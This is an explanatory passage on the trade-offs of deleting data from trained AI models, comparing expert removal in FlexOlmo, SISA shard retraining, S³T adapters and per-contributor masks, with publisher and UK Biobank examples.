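Deletion by unit is efficient only when the request covers the whole unit. Each FlexOlmo owner trains its expert on 50 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a publisher has to delete one article of 1,000 tokens, removing the expert discards 50 million times as much text as the request covers. The publisher can instead retrain the expert without the article, but that is the same work as retraining a shard in SISA.

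Smaller units waste less data, but they can make the model less accurate. In Mahi's experiment without the gating network, going from two shards to three lowered accuracy from 66% to 53%. As a compromise for single records, an operator using S³T can switch off the affected adapters and restore the rest of the slice at the next retraining.

S³T, merging and FlexOlmo also can't delete anything that the starting model already contains, and neither can SISA on a pretrained network. The FlexOlmo team used an automatic classifier to separate news from the public web text, and any article it missed would have stayed in the public model. Other people may also have quoted the article on public websites. In either case, removing the news expert would leave the article's influence in the base model, much as O³ leaves deleted information in its frozen weights.

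Contributor-level deletion would be most useful to the UK Biobank. Storage might be manageable, because masks for its half a million volunteers would take about 600 gigabytes at the rate in the Reddit experiment. But masks tailor a model to one contributor, while medical researchers usually need a model that works for everyone, including people who never contributed. They would have to use the merged model without masks, which was 15 points less accurate than a jointly trained model in the Reddit experiment.
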